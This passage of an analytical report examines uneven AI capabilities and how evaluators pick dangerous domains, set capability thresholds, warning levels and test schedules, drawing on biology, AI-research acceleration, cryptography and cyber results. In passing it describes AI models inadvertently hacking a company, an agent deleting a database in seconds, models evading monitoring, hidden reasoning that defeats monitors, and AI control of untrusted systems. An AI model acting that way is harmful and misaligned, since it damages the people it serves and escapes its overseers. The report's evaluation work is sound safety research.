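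In a second experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to give only the hard problems to the AI. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when it appeared as a plain "black box".

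This supports the warning, though each group had fewer than 60 people. The mistake also did little harm, since giving everything to the AI would solve 66% of the problems and the best policy would solve 72%. The same mistake would do far more harm in work where one error causes lasting damage.

People can also make the opposite mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents wrong answers from a parenting chatbot. Some missed the point in a way a person might, and others were bizarre, like answering a question about car seats with advice on baby food. Parents had rated the two kinds equally useless, but 49% of those who saw the first kind chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the second.

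Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to find the same reaction but didn't. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and then bid to use it, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

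The number of errors mattered more, but not by much. Average bids fell from 27 to 21 cents as the error rate rose from 10% to 50%. If those rates had carried over to the participants' own requests, the value of access to the tool would have fallen from 45 to 25 cents. Seeing a tool fail may therefore do less to make people careful than safety planners would assume.

Unevenness is hazardous mainly when users can't tell where the gaps are. Anthis and colleagues point out that a calculator's abilities are very uneven, yet everybody knows what it can't do. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about models that are good on average but hard to use well. A model's answers may give little warning of its gaps. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on only 7% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and Anthropic's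 on 39%.

### The case that gaps protect people

An uneven model may also be safer. Morris and colleagues suggest that a specialist with large gaps can't carry out a complicated plan alone, so people have to step in. That limits the harm it could do by itself and gives somebody a chance to notice what it is doing.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence as the hardest to control. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be autonomous and intelligent, but it would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control because it could only drive.

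The following example compares two invented models on a harmful project that needs four independent skills. They have the same average success rate.

| | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each skill | 99%, 99%, 99%, 3% | 75%, 75%, 75%, 75% |
| Average | 75% | 75% |
| Completes the project alone | 3% | 32% |
| Completes it with a person who reliably supplies the weakest skill | 97% | 42% |

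The even model is about ten times as likely as the uneven one to succeed alone, but with the right human partner, the uneven model is more than twice as likely to succeed as the even one. The argument that gaps protect people is therefore much stronger for harm a model does by itself than for harm a person does with its help.

The user's abilities matter as much as the model's. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares an attacker's route to causing harm to a ladder with some rungs already in place. A trained expert or a state programme starts with more rungs than a novice, so the same model may supply all the rungs they lack but still leave a novice far short.

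Even when a model acts alone, a gap in its abilities protects people only if the model can't get around it. Coey expects people to design new sequences of tasks in which an AI is good at every step, because that would be profitable. Someone planning an attack could do the same, or use a second program to fill the gap. The obvious gaps in 2026's models also didn't prevent OpenAI models from inadvertently hacking the company Hugging Face that July, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

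If gaps in ability hold a model back, the most worrying sign may be that they are closing. Morris and colleagues write of a rising "floor", meaning the general level of ability beneath a model's peaks, not the consistency of its answers. Complex attacks require reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge together, so a higher and more even floor may mean that a model is becoming able to carry out a whole attack. If the model lacks only one of the necessary skills, it could gain this ability suddenly.

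Morris and colleagues want evaluators to track both a model's weakest and strongest abilities, because a sudden jump in one ability could take everyone by surprise if evaluators watched only the weakest. They also call for research into how different measures of unevenness relate to real risks.

### What evidence would decide

The most useful study would compare models that have the same average ability but different profiles. Such pairs are hard to find, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Researchers could instead make them by removing one skill from a copy of a model. The Singapore Consensus describes unlearning techniques that remove chosen abilities, though some useful ones are lost too.

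Researchers could then give each version long projects in a sealed test environment, alone and with human partners of varying skill. If gaps protect people, the version missing a skill should stall at the steps that need it, and people should have to intervene there. If it completes those steps another way, the protection is weak. To test the Golem Problem, researchers could remove some of a model's grasp of context, leave its technical skill intact, and count the destructive mistakes it makes per hundred tasks.

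Such a study would also have to keep the model's tendencies the same. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) assessed 13 leading models on their motives, their ability to cause harm and their evasion of monitoring. The risk varied systematically between models, and ability alone didn't explain the differences. A safer result from one model might therefore reflect its tendencies rather than the shape of its profile.

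### The order in which abilities arrive

Uneven progress also means that some abilities arrive long before others. In her 2025 talk, Toner argued that this greatly widens the range of possible futures, because each new ability affects who holds power and what people develop next. She called her thoughts on the consequences tentative.

The ability to attack may arrive before the ability to defend. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Replacement cryptography is available but takes time to install. The two companies had planned to switch their own systems over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The weaknesses had always existed, and an attacker who had found them first could have used them throughout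 the changeover.

Toner argues for promoting defensive uses of AI early, such as protecting computer networks, preparing for epidemics and doing safety research. If progress is uneven, these uses may lag behind unless somebody works on them now, whereas defenders could wait for better AI if all abilities rose together. An open letter in August 2026 similarly urged organisations to use a "defenders' window" to fix weaknesses that had built up for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

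A tool that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their findings for this reason and are withholding their methods. Defensive work is easier to justify when it helps only the defender, as installing repairs faster does.

It isn't certain that attackers benefit more than defenders. Cotra and Narayanan debated this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). Narayanan accepted that an attacker can probe a million points and needs only one way in, but argued that defenders can also automate their searches and set up several barriers. He wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like one that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran until 2016, to measure which side was gaining. He also thought that facing weak models first would let society build up defences gradually. Cotra doubted that people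 could rely on some AI systems to restrain others, since powerful systems might work together against human control.

AI may also speed up the development of more capable models before it helps much with safety research. Morris and colleagues note that programming slows much AI research, so a model that excels at code could accelerate it even if the model had no good research ideas. Safety research needs programming too, but it also depends on judging which questions matter. A leading model did poorly at this in Baig and colleagues' test.

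Finally, models may become able to act before anyone can supervise them properly. The database deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for any person to review. Toner expects teams of people and AI to remain useful for a long time, and she considers this a good sign for AI control, which uses some AI systems to monitor and restrict others that may not be trustworthy. But a monitor also has an uneven profile, and it offers little protection if it is weak where the other model is strong.

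### Harms that allow many attempts and harms that allow one

Whether a model's best or worst performance matters more depends on the harm. Coey's rule is that the best matters when one success is enough, and the worst when one failure could be catastrophic. Best performance therefore matters more for an attacker who can keep trying, and worst performance matters more for a defender or an agent working without supervision.

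Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a computer on each attempt. If it makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that the defender stops them all is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the model has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Halving its success rate to 2.5% per attempt would still leave it with a 72% chance.

Repeated attempts at a task are often not independent, because a model may fail for the same reason every time, as happened with some of Kelly and colleagues' questions. The table shows three situations in which the average success rate is 5%.

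| What the 5% means | 50 attempts on one target |
|---|---|
| Every target gives way 5% of the time | 92% |
| Half the targets never give way, and the rest do so 10% of the time | 50% |
| One target in 20 always gives way, and the rest never do | 5% |

In all three cases, an attacker who will accept any target can try 50 unrelated ones once each and have a 92% chance of at least one success. A criminal looking for any badly protected company therefore has a better chance than one who has to get into a particular bank.

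Attempts can affect each other. A failed break-in may set off an alarm and lead the defender to block the rest, which lowers the attacker's chances. An attacker who learns from each failure has better chances than calculated. Retrying also helps only if the attacker can tell which attempt worked. Success is obvious when a program opens a locked file, but not when a model proposes 50 recipes that each take a month to test.

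Other harms allow only one attempt, perhaps because a failure exposes the attacker or uses up scarce materials. The success rate on a single attempt is then the right measure, and 5% is much less alarming. For harms that allow retries, evaluators should estimate the chance of at least one success in as many attempts as an attacker could make, both on one target and across many. For an unsupervised agent whose mistakes nobody can undo, they should measure how often it completes a long series of tasks without a destructive error.

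## Choosing the domains where a jump would matter

Few evaluators can run that many trials for every ability a model might gain, so they have to choose a few domains to watch closely. The fastest-improving abilities aren't always the right ones to watch, because a model can become far better at geometry without making any harm easier to cause, while a modest gain elsewhere might remove the last obstacle to a disaster.

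### Working back from a harm

It is better to start with a serious harm and work back to the skills it needs. Suppose a financial regulator worries that criminals will use a model to defraud hundreds of thousands of people within a few weeks. She lists the broad stages of such a fraud and records, for each one, how much a current model can do and what other obstacles the criminals face. The entries below are invented.

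| Stage | What a model can do | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Find likely victims | Most of the work | Few |
| Make contact convincingly | Most of the work | Spam filters and public warnings |
| Keep a victim's trust for several weeks | Little, because it contradicts itself | Relatives who notice |
| Move the money out of reach | Little without experienced criminals | Bank limits, delays and identity checks |

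The middle column should describe what the model could do for a determined criminal. Evaluators therefore need to give the model good tools and plenty of effort, and test a version that doesn't refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that some tests used a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

An experienced gang already knows how to move money, so its bottleneck is keeping a victim's trust. Because the success rates of the stages multiply, a gain in that skill would help the gang far more than better writing would. The same gain wouldn't be enough for a novice, who would still have no way to move the money. The regulator should repeat the exercise for a novice, an organised group and a government, because each may lack something different.

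She then asks what would still prevent the fraud if the model gained the missing skill tomorrow. If banks would block most of the transfers, a jump would be a good reason to test their controls but not yet an emergency.

This last question can reverse the order of priorities. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of gaining the skill still needed to cause one harm within a year, but other obstacles would stop 99% of attempts. For a second harm, the chance is only 10%, but other obstacles would stop only half of the attempts. If one attempt follows each gain, the chance of harm is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5%, in the first case and 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, in the second. If the harms are equally bad, the second deserves more attention, even though its jump is five times less likely.

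The time needed to respond matters too. If defenders would need three years to replace vulnerable equipment, a warning issued when the model gains the skill comes three years too late. Evaluators have to watch such a domain while the model is still poor at it.

AI developers usually find the column of other obstacles the hardest to fill in, because banks, hospitals and suppliers know their own defences better than developers do. The column also needs regular review, since an obstacle can disappear without any change in the model.

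### What the leading developers track

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that lists the dangerous abilities the company looks for and sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger precautions. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on such frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

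In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gave five criteria for tracking a domain. The ability must be measurable and offer a plausible route to harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be net new, meaning people couldn't have caused it on the same scale with older tools, such as those of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

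Three domains met all five criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI kept studying several other abilities, such as undermining safeguards, without setting thresholds for them. It dropped persuasion, which had been on its 2023 list.

The fraud in the example might fail the last criterion, because banks can repay stolen money. The requirement that OpenAI can measure an ability is harder to defend, since it concerns the evaluator's tools and not the danger. An ability that nobody can measure may arrive unnoticed, which is a reason to give it more attention.

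The table compares that version with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, and with Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Domain | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic training to make known weapons; replaces the scarce experts needed for new ones | "High": helps novices to make known weapons. "Critical": helps experts to make new ones, or does all the work itself | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm (also covers nuclear and radiological weapons) |
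| Computer attacks | No threshold | "High": removes bottlenecks to attacks on a large scale. "Critical": attacks well-defended systems without human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| AI research | Replaces all the company's researchers, or AI progress doubles in speed | "High": like giving every researcher a skilled assistant engineer. "Critical": fully automates research, or makes progress five times as fast | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates any of Google's AI research teams |
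| Other | Models with enough access and skill to carry out sabotage with catastrophic results | Studied without thresholds | Manipulates people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings; an exploratory approach to models that resist control |

Each of these thresholds describes an effect on the world rather than a test score, so somebody has to judge whether the test results show that a threshold has been met. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will be decisive.

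A threshold for uplift, the extra help a model gives, also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has a model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best models of 2023 as its baseline. Suppose each of five releases makes a novice 20% more likely to succeed than the release before. No single increase looks alarming, but comparing the fifth release with a fixed baseline shows that together they multiply the chance of success by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5.

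Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023. In the first version, it promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, in February 2026, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it clearly leads every competitor and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But in most situations, crossing a threshold now leads to more analysis and disclosure instead of an automatic halt.

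The list of dangers has changed as well. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently would trigger further testing instead of stronger protections. It added AI research to the list the same year. In May 2026 it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which now depends on whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists it would otherwise need. The new threshold directly describes a bottleneck, since Anthropic considers scarce expertise the main barrier to such weapons.

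Google DeepMind added manipulation in its September 2025 version, not long after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Two companies with much the same evidence reached opposite decisions, which suggests that the criteria leave a lot to judgment.

### Biology

All three companies track biology because a human-caused epidemic could kill a great many people and could not be reversed. An attack needs planning, materials, laboratory work and a way to spread the result. Models help most with planning and advice, but laboratory work also takes hands-on skill, and suppliers can refuse suspicious orders. It is difficult to determine how much of what prevents an attack is a lack of knowledge that a model can supply.

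One part of that knowledge is troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed. The Virology Capabilities Test, by the research groups SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, measures this with hard questions about laboratory procedures. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a model from spring 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on the same questions they answered.

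The Forecasting Research Institute used this test in a 2025 study of how much AI might raise the risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters chosen for their strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78% of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

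Participants estimated the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, first as a baseline and then for thirteen scenarios in which models gained various abilities. The median expert estimate was 0.3% a year at baseline and 1.5% if models could match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. If the annual risk stayed constant, that increase would raise the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years from about 3% to about 14%.

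The participants expected models to match the virologists only years later, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level in the year of the study. If the experts' estimates are right, the risk was already five times the baseline before most of them expected it to start rising.

That conclusion calls for caution. Someone who imagines models matching virologists years from now may also imagine cheaper laboratory equipment and much better AI in general. An early match arrives without those changes, so the estimate for the scenario may be too high for 2025. The epidemics are also so rare that it could take decades to tell whether 0.3% or 1.5% was closer to the truth. Participants who forecast AI progress poorly may still have judged the biology well, because the two require different expertise.

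A model's good answers to written questions may not help a beginner at a laboratory bench. On another test of laboratory procedures, OpenAI's later GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8%, below the experts' 54%. An uplift trial measures practical help directly. Researchers randomly give some people access to a model and compare their results with those of people who don't have it.

The nonprofit Active Site ran such a trial in mid-2025 with 153 novices, who attempted ordinary molecular biology tasks over several weeks. Five of the 76 people who had only the internet completed all three core tasks, as did four of the 77 who could also use language models. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the trial found no clear benefit for the work as a whole.

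These results surprised most forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict them. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group would complete the three tasks, but 7% did. The forecasters also expected models to help more than they did.

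Forecasters therefore underestimated how soon models would do well on a virology test and overestimated how much models would help people in a laboratory. An evaluator who treated the test as a measure of the whole danger would have raised an alarm in 2025 about a skill that wasn't enough on its own to get novices through the laboratory work.

The trial doesn't prove that models are harmless either. With only nine successes in total, it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The models it tested are now more than a year old, and it didn't include trained biologists, who have fewer gaps for a model to fill.

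By April 2026, Anthropic was running uplift trials on virology procedures and catastrophic scenarios. It judged that Claude Mythos Preview, with its safeguards in place, left the risk from known types of weapon "very low but not negligible". It judged the risk from new types to be "low", with substantial uncertainty.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the experts thought that mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, together with safeguards on models, would bring the risk back close to its baseline. The suppliers' controls are therefore worth tracking alongside the models, because the same model would pose a greater danger if screening became easier to avoid.

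### AI research

A model that speeds up AI research could make jumps in every other domain come sooner. Anthropic gives this as a reason to evaluate automated AI research before other kinds of automated research. It adds that AI research suits models' current strengths and is easier to assess than most domains.

Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, as long as automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81.

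Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's attempt to find out how close Anthropic was. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October. They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

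METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

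METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration in the next year.

Companies also use computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this accounts for much of the gain. Tadepalli uses a simple model of research:

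progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

If AI doubled the amount of research labour and nothing else changed, progress would be about 1.46 (2^0.55) times as fast. Labour alone would have to grow about 3.5-fold to double the pace. But a company whose researchers can test more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing. If labour and computing both doubled, the pace would double, and labour would account for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Some of the extra labour could come from new employees, which would reduce AI's share further. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is less than half.

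Someone could accept this arithmetic and still attribute most of the acceleration to AI, if the company bought the extra computing because AI had made its researchers more productive. The disagreement makes little difference to Anthropic's threshold, which requires only that automation could plausibly be a substantial cause. It matters more for the response, because if experiments need that much computing, regulators could slow the process by limiting computing, as Tadepalli suggests.

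The larger difficulty is that outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both organisations had seen it and were still very unsure how to interpret it. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models. Much of the data came from tasks with clear answers, whereas in METR's own tests models were still weak at work requiring judgment.

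Anthropic's conclusion changed within nine months. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but said that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report from that month and found that its case on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. In April, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had improved faster than the previous trend, but attributed the faster improvement to causes other than AI-accelerated research.

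In its public risk report for August, Anthropic said AI had less than doubled the speed of research. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

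On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the declaration concerns the direction of the company's research and the earlier statement a single model. An evaluator who tests each model separately can therefore miss a change that is visible only across several releases.

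METR (2026) also evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this finding mainly on information from Anthropic and on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task in which the aim is to train a small language model quickly. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

This was a much lighter check than the eleven-week assessment. METR recorded its observations on 23 September, used the model remotely and relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It drafted the summary and approved the final text after Anthropic had the chance to edit it. The verdict on verifiable tasks is therefore based partly on the developer's own account. The verdict on full automation is a judgment, because no single test could settle that question.

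Some gains in ability make other dangers harder to notice. For example, a model that can reason without writing its reasoning down is harder to monitor in any domain.

### Domains that lists miss

The weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 show how a serious ability can appear outside the named domains. The July version of Anthropic's policy, which was still current according to a policy page last updated on 2 December, has no threshold for cryptography or for computer attacks of any kind. The 2025 frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover computer attacks in general, which broken encryption could help, but neither sets a threshold for finding flaws in the underlying mathematics.

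Anthropic says both companies look for such weaknesses by testing models' cryptographic abilities before release, partly to give defenders time to act. They reported these weaknesses to the US government and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The newer post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Since the companies haven't named the affected systems, outsiders can't yet judge how much harm an attacker could have done.

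Working back from the harm would have put cryptography on the list. The harm is that somebody reads or forges communications that the public believes are secure. A government may already be able to intercept messages, so its bottleneck would be finding the mathematical weakness. By autumn 2026, mathematics was among the fastest-improving abilities of leading models. Little other protection remained, because organisations take years to replace their cryptography. This is easier to see in hindsight, but the reasoning uses only facts known before the announcement.

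The lack of a threshold for computer attacks in Anthropic's policy is a clearer omission, because the danger was well known. In April, in its most consequential precaution of the spring, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company gave it to selected partners for defensive work instead. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the policy's requirements were not the reason for this decision.

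Critics of fixed lists can argue that a list directs money, staff and outside scrutiny towards the dangers that somebody thought of first. Anthropic's rules, for example, require a full external review only when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold. A model that could break important cryptography but couldn't speed up AI research would not trigger this requirement, although the trust that oversees the company could still request a review.

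Lists also change more slowly than models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) notes that its analysis of misaligned models is limited partly by the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly with scale. Anthropic raised a similar concern in 2024, when it stopped specifying its tests in advance because predefined tests might miss emerging risks.

Defenders of lists can reply that a company without one could see its test results before deciding which abilities count as dangerous. A list fixed in advance makes that harder and lets outsiders compare one model with the next. The list also needn't be complete. Anthropic's policy lists the dangers its risk reports must cover at a minimum, and the company handles others under separate policies. Both omissions became known because the companies tested more than their frameworks required.

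That reply is a good reason to keep a list, but it depends on developers choosing to look beyond it. Nobody outside Anthropic could have held the company to a cryptography threshold that didn't exist, and a less careful company might not have run the tests. A framework could reduce this dependence by requiring developers to search for unlisted dangers with every major release and to publish what the search covered.

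Such a search can start from the skills in which the model has recently improved most. For each skill, the evaluator asks specialists in different fields which harms have been held back by the lack of it. If a specialist names a plausible harm, the evaluator works through its stages and the other obstacles to it, as the regulator did for fraud. An evaluator who had asked a cryptographer this question about mathematics in September would probably have heard about broken encryption early in the conversation.

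## Setting warning levels and judging a jump

After choosing a domain to watch, an evaluator has to decide in advance which test result will trigger action and how often to test. Both decisions depend on how fast the ability is growing. If a new model scores far above the forecast, someone has to judge whether the gain is real and what it changes. Computer security, where models improved abruptly in 2026, is the best-documented case so far.

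### Fitting a trend

The financial regulator from the previous section worries about models that could keep a fraud victim's trust for several weeks. To track this skill, she has models hold long conversations with simulated customers. She records how many days pass before half of the conversations contain a serious contradiction. (Her figures are invented.) She plots the best model's result at each date on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. The doubling time is

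d = t / log₂(b / a)

where *a* is an earlier result, *b* is a later one and *t* is the number of months between them. If the result rises from half a day to two days in 9.4 months, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is 4.7 months.

Two results can't show whether growth was steady, so she should include every leading model she can test in the same way. She should also refit the line with each model left out in turn, to check whether any one of them determines the answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports this check for its tests of cyber skills. The doubling time was 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model moved it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Even that narrow range could mean growth of anywhere from 5.3 to 7.6 times a year.

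Before each new model's release, the regulator extends the trend line to the release date and writes down a forecast with a range. She counts a result above the range as a jump. Without a written range, she could call almost any good result either expected or surprising.

### Placing the warning level

The warning level has to be well below the point of concern, because people need time to respond. Say the regulator's point of concern is 28 days, banks need six months to tighten their controls on transfers, and she tests every three months. In the worst case, a model passes the warning level the day after a test. She finds out three months later, and the banks finish six months after that, so the ability has had nine months to grow. The highest safe warning level is therefore

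W = C / 2^((T + R + J) / d)

Here *C* is the point of concern, *T* is the number of months between tests, and *R* is the number of months needed to respond. *J* is an allowance, in months of normal progress, for a model that arrives ahead of the trend.

| Doubling time | Warning level with no allowance for a jump | Warning level with a seven-month allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 12.8 days | 7.0 days |
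| 4.7 months | 7.4 days | 2.6 days |
| 3.6 months | 4.9 days | 1.3 days |

Seven months is a realistic allowance, since Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts one model about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. If the best current model lasts two days and the ability doubles every 3.6 months, the ability has already passed the regulator's warning level and she should talk to the banks now. Acting this early wastes money if growth slows, so she can set two levels, with cheap steps such as monthly testing at the lower one and expensive steps such as delaying every large transfer at the higher one.

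Overestimating an ability's doubling time can remove much of the notice that a warning level was meant to give. An ability that doubles every eight months grows 2.8 times in a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 5.9 times. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber skills from eight months to 4.7. A warning level set using the November estimate to give nine months' notice would have given just over five at the faster rate.

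Because measurements are also uncertain, it is safer to compare the warning level with the top of the interval around an estimate and accept some false alarms. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was 12 hours, with an interval that extended to 66 hours. The central estimate would not have triggered a 20-hour warning level, even though the true value could easily have been higher than 20.

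### How often to test

At the latest rate, ability on software tasks doubles every 3.6 months. That means it grows by a factor of 3.2 between tests six months apart, or 1.8 between tests three months apart.

Testing on fixed dates isn't enough, because a model can change without changing its name. In spring 2026 AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and got better results from the later one. Developers also use models before the public hears of them. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before announcing the model. Early signs in training had suggested that it would be very capable, so before giving staff access, the company held a 24-hour review of its behaviour, which it had never done before.

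An evaluator might run a cheap automatic test every month and a full test every quarter. They should run an extra full test whenever a developer starts using a new version, even internally, or somebody builds a much better scaffold.

A developer that restricts a dangerous model gives defenders extra time, but only until others catch up. AISI found that two open-weight models (ones anyone can download), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If defenders need nine months to replace vulnerable equipment and the gap is four to seven months, they have to start two to five months before the first closed model becomes dangerous.

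### When a low score is reassuring

Because a poor setup can hide an ability, a low score shouldn't reassure anyone until skilled people have tried hard to raise it.

AISI's trend tests use a simple scaffold and limit each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). Under this limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do, but keeps it so that models from different dates can be compared.

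Evaluators need to keep the setup the same to measure a trend, but they need the strongest setup available to check whether a model is still below a warning level. The gap between the two results may also grow, because AISI finds that recent models gain the most from larger budgets. A trend measured on a small budget can therefore understate how fast the danger is growing.

To check whether a low score reflects the model's limit, the evaluator can use a version of the model that doesn't refuse and repeatedly double the budget while improving the tools and prompts. If the score keeps rising, the evaluator hasn't found the limit. If it levels off well below the warning level, even after a skilled team has spent two weeks trying to raise it, that is good evidence for now that the model is below that level. The evaluator should publish how much effort the team put in, since a government or a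 criminal group might put in more.

### When a test becomes too easy

A saturated test can't give a warning. The longest task in AISI's collection takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit. AISI could tell that the model's time horizon was long, but not how long. After a result like this, an evaluator should assume, until a harder test shows otherwise, that the model may have passed any warning level beyond the test's range.

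Tighter limits can make a saturated test useful again. Without its token limit, AISI could not calculate time horizons at all, because success rates would be too high. But a tight limit means the test measures whether a model can do a task with few resources, rather than whether it can do the task at all.

Harder tests are better but take time to build. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for much longer than it did. OpenAI's models solved it on first use. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2.6 in five months, so test builders have to design for models that don't exist yet.

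Several levels of difficulty also help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results from FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The elite challenges leave room to measure improvement in later models. The difficulty labels only roughly match what models find difficult, since Sol did slightly better on the challenges labeled hard than on those labeled easy.

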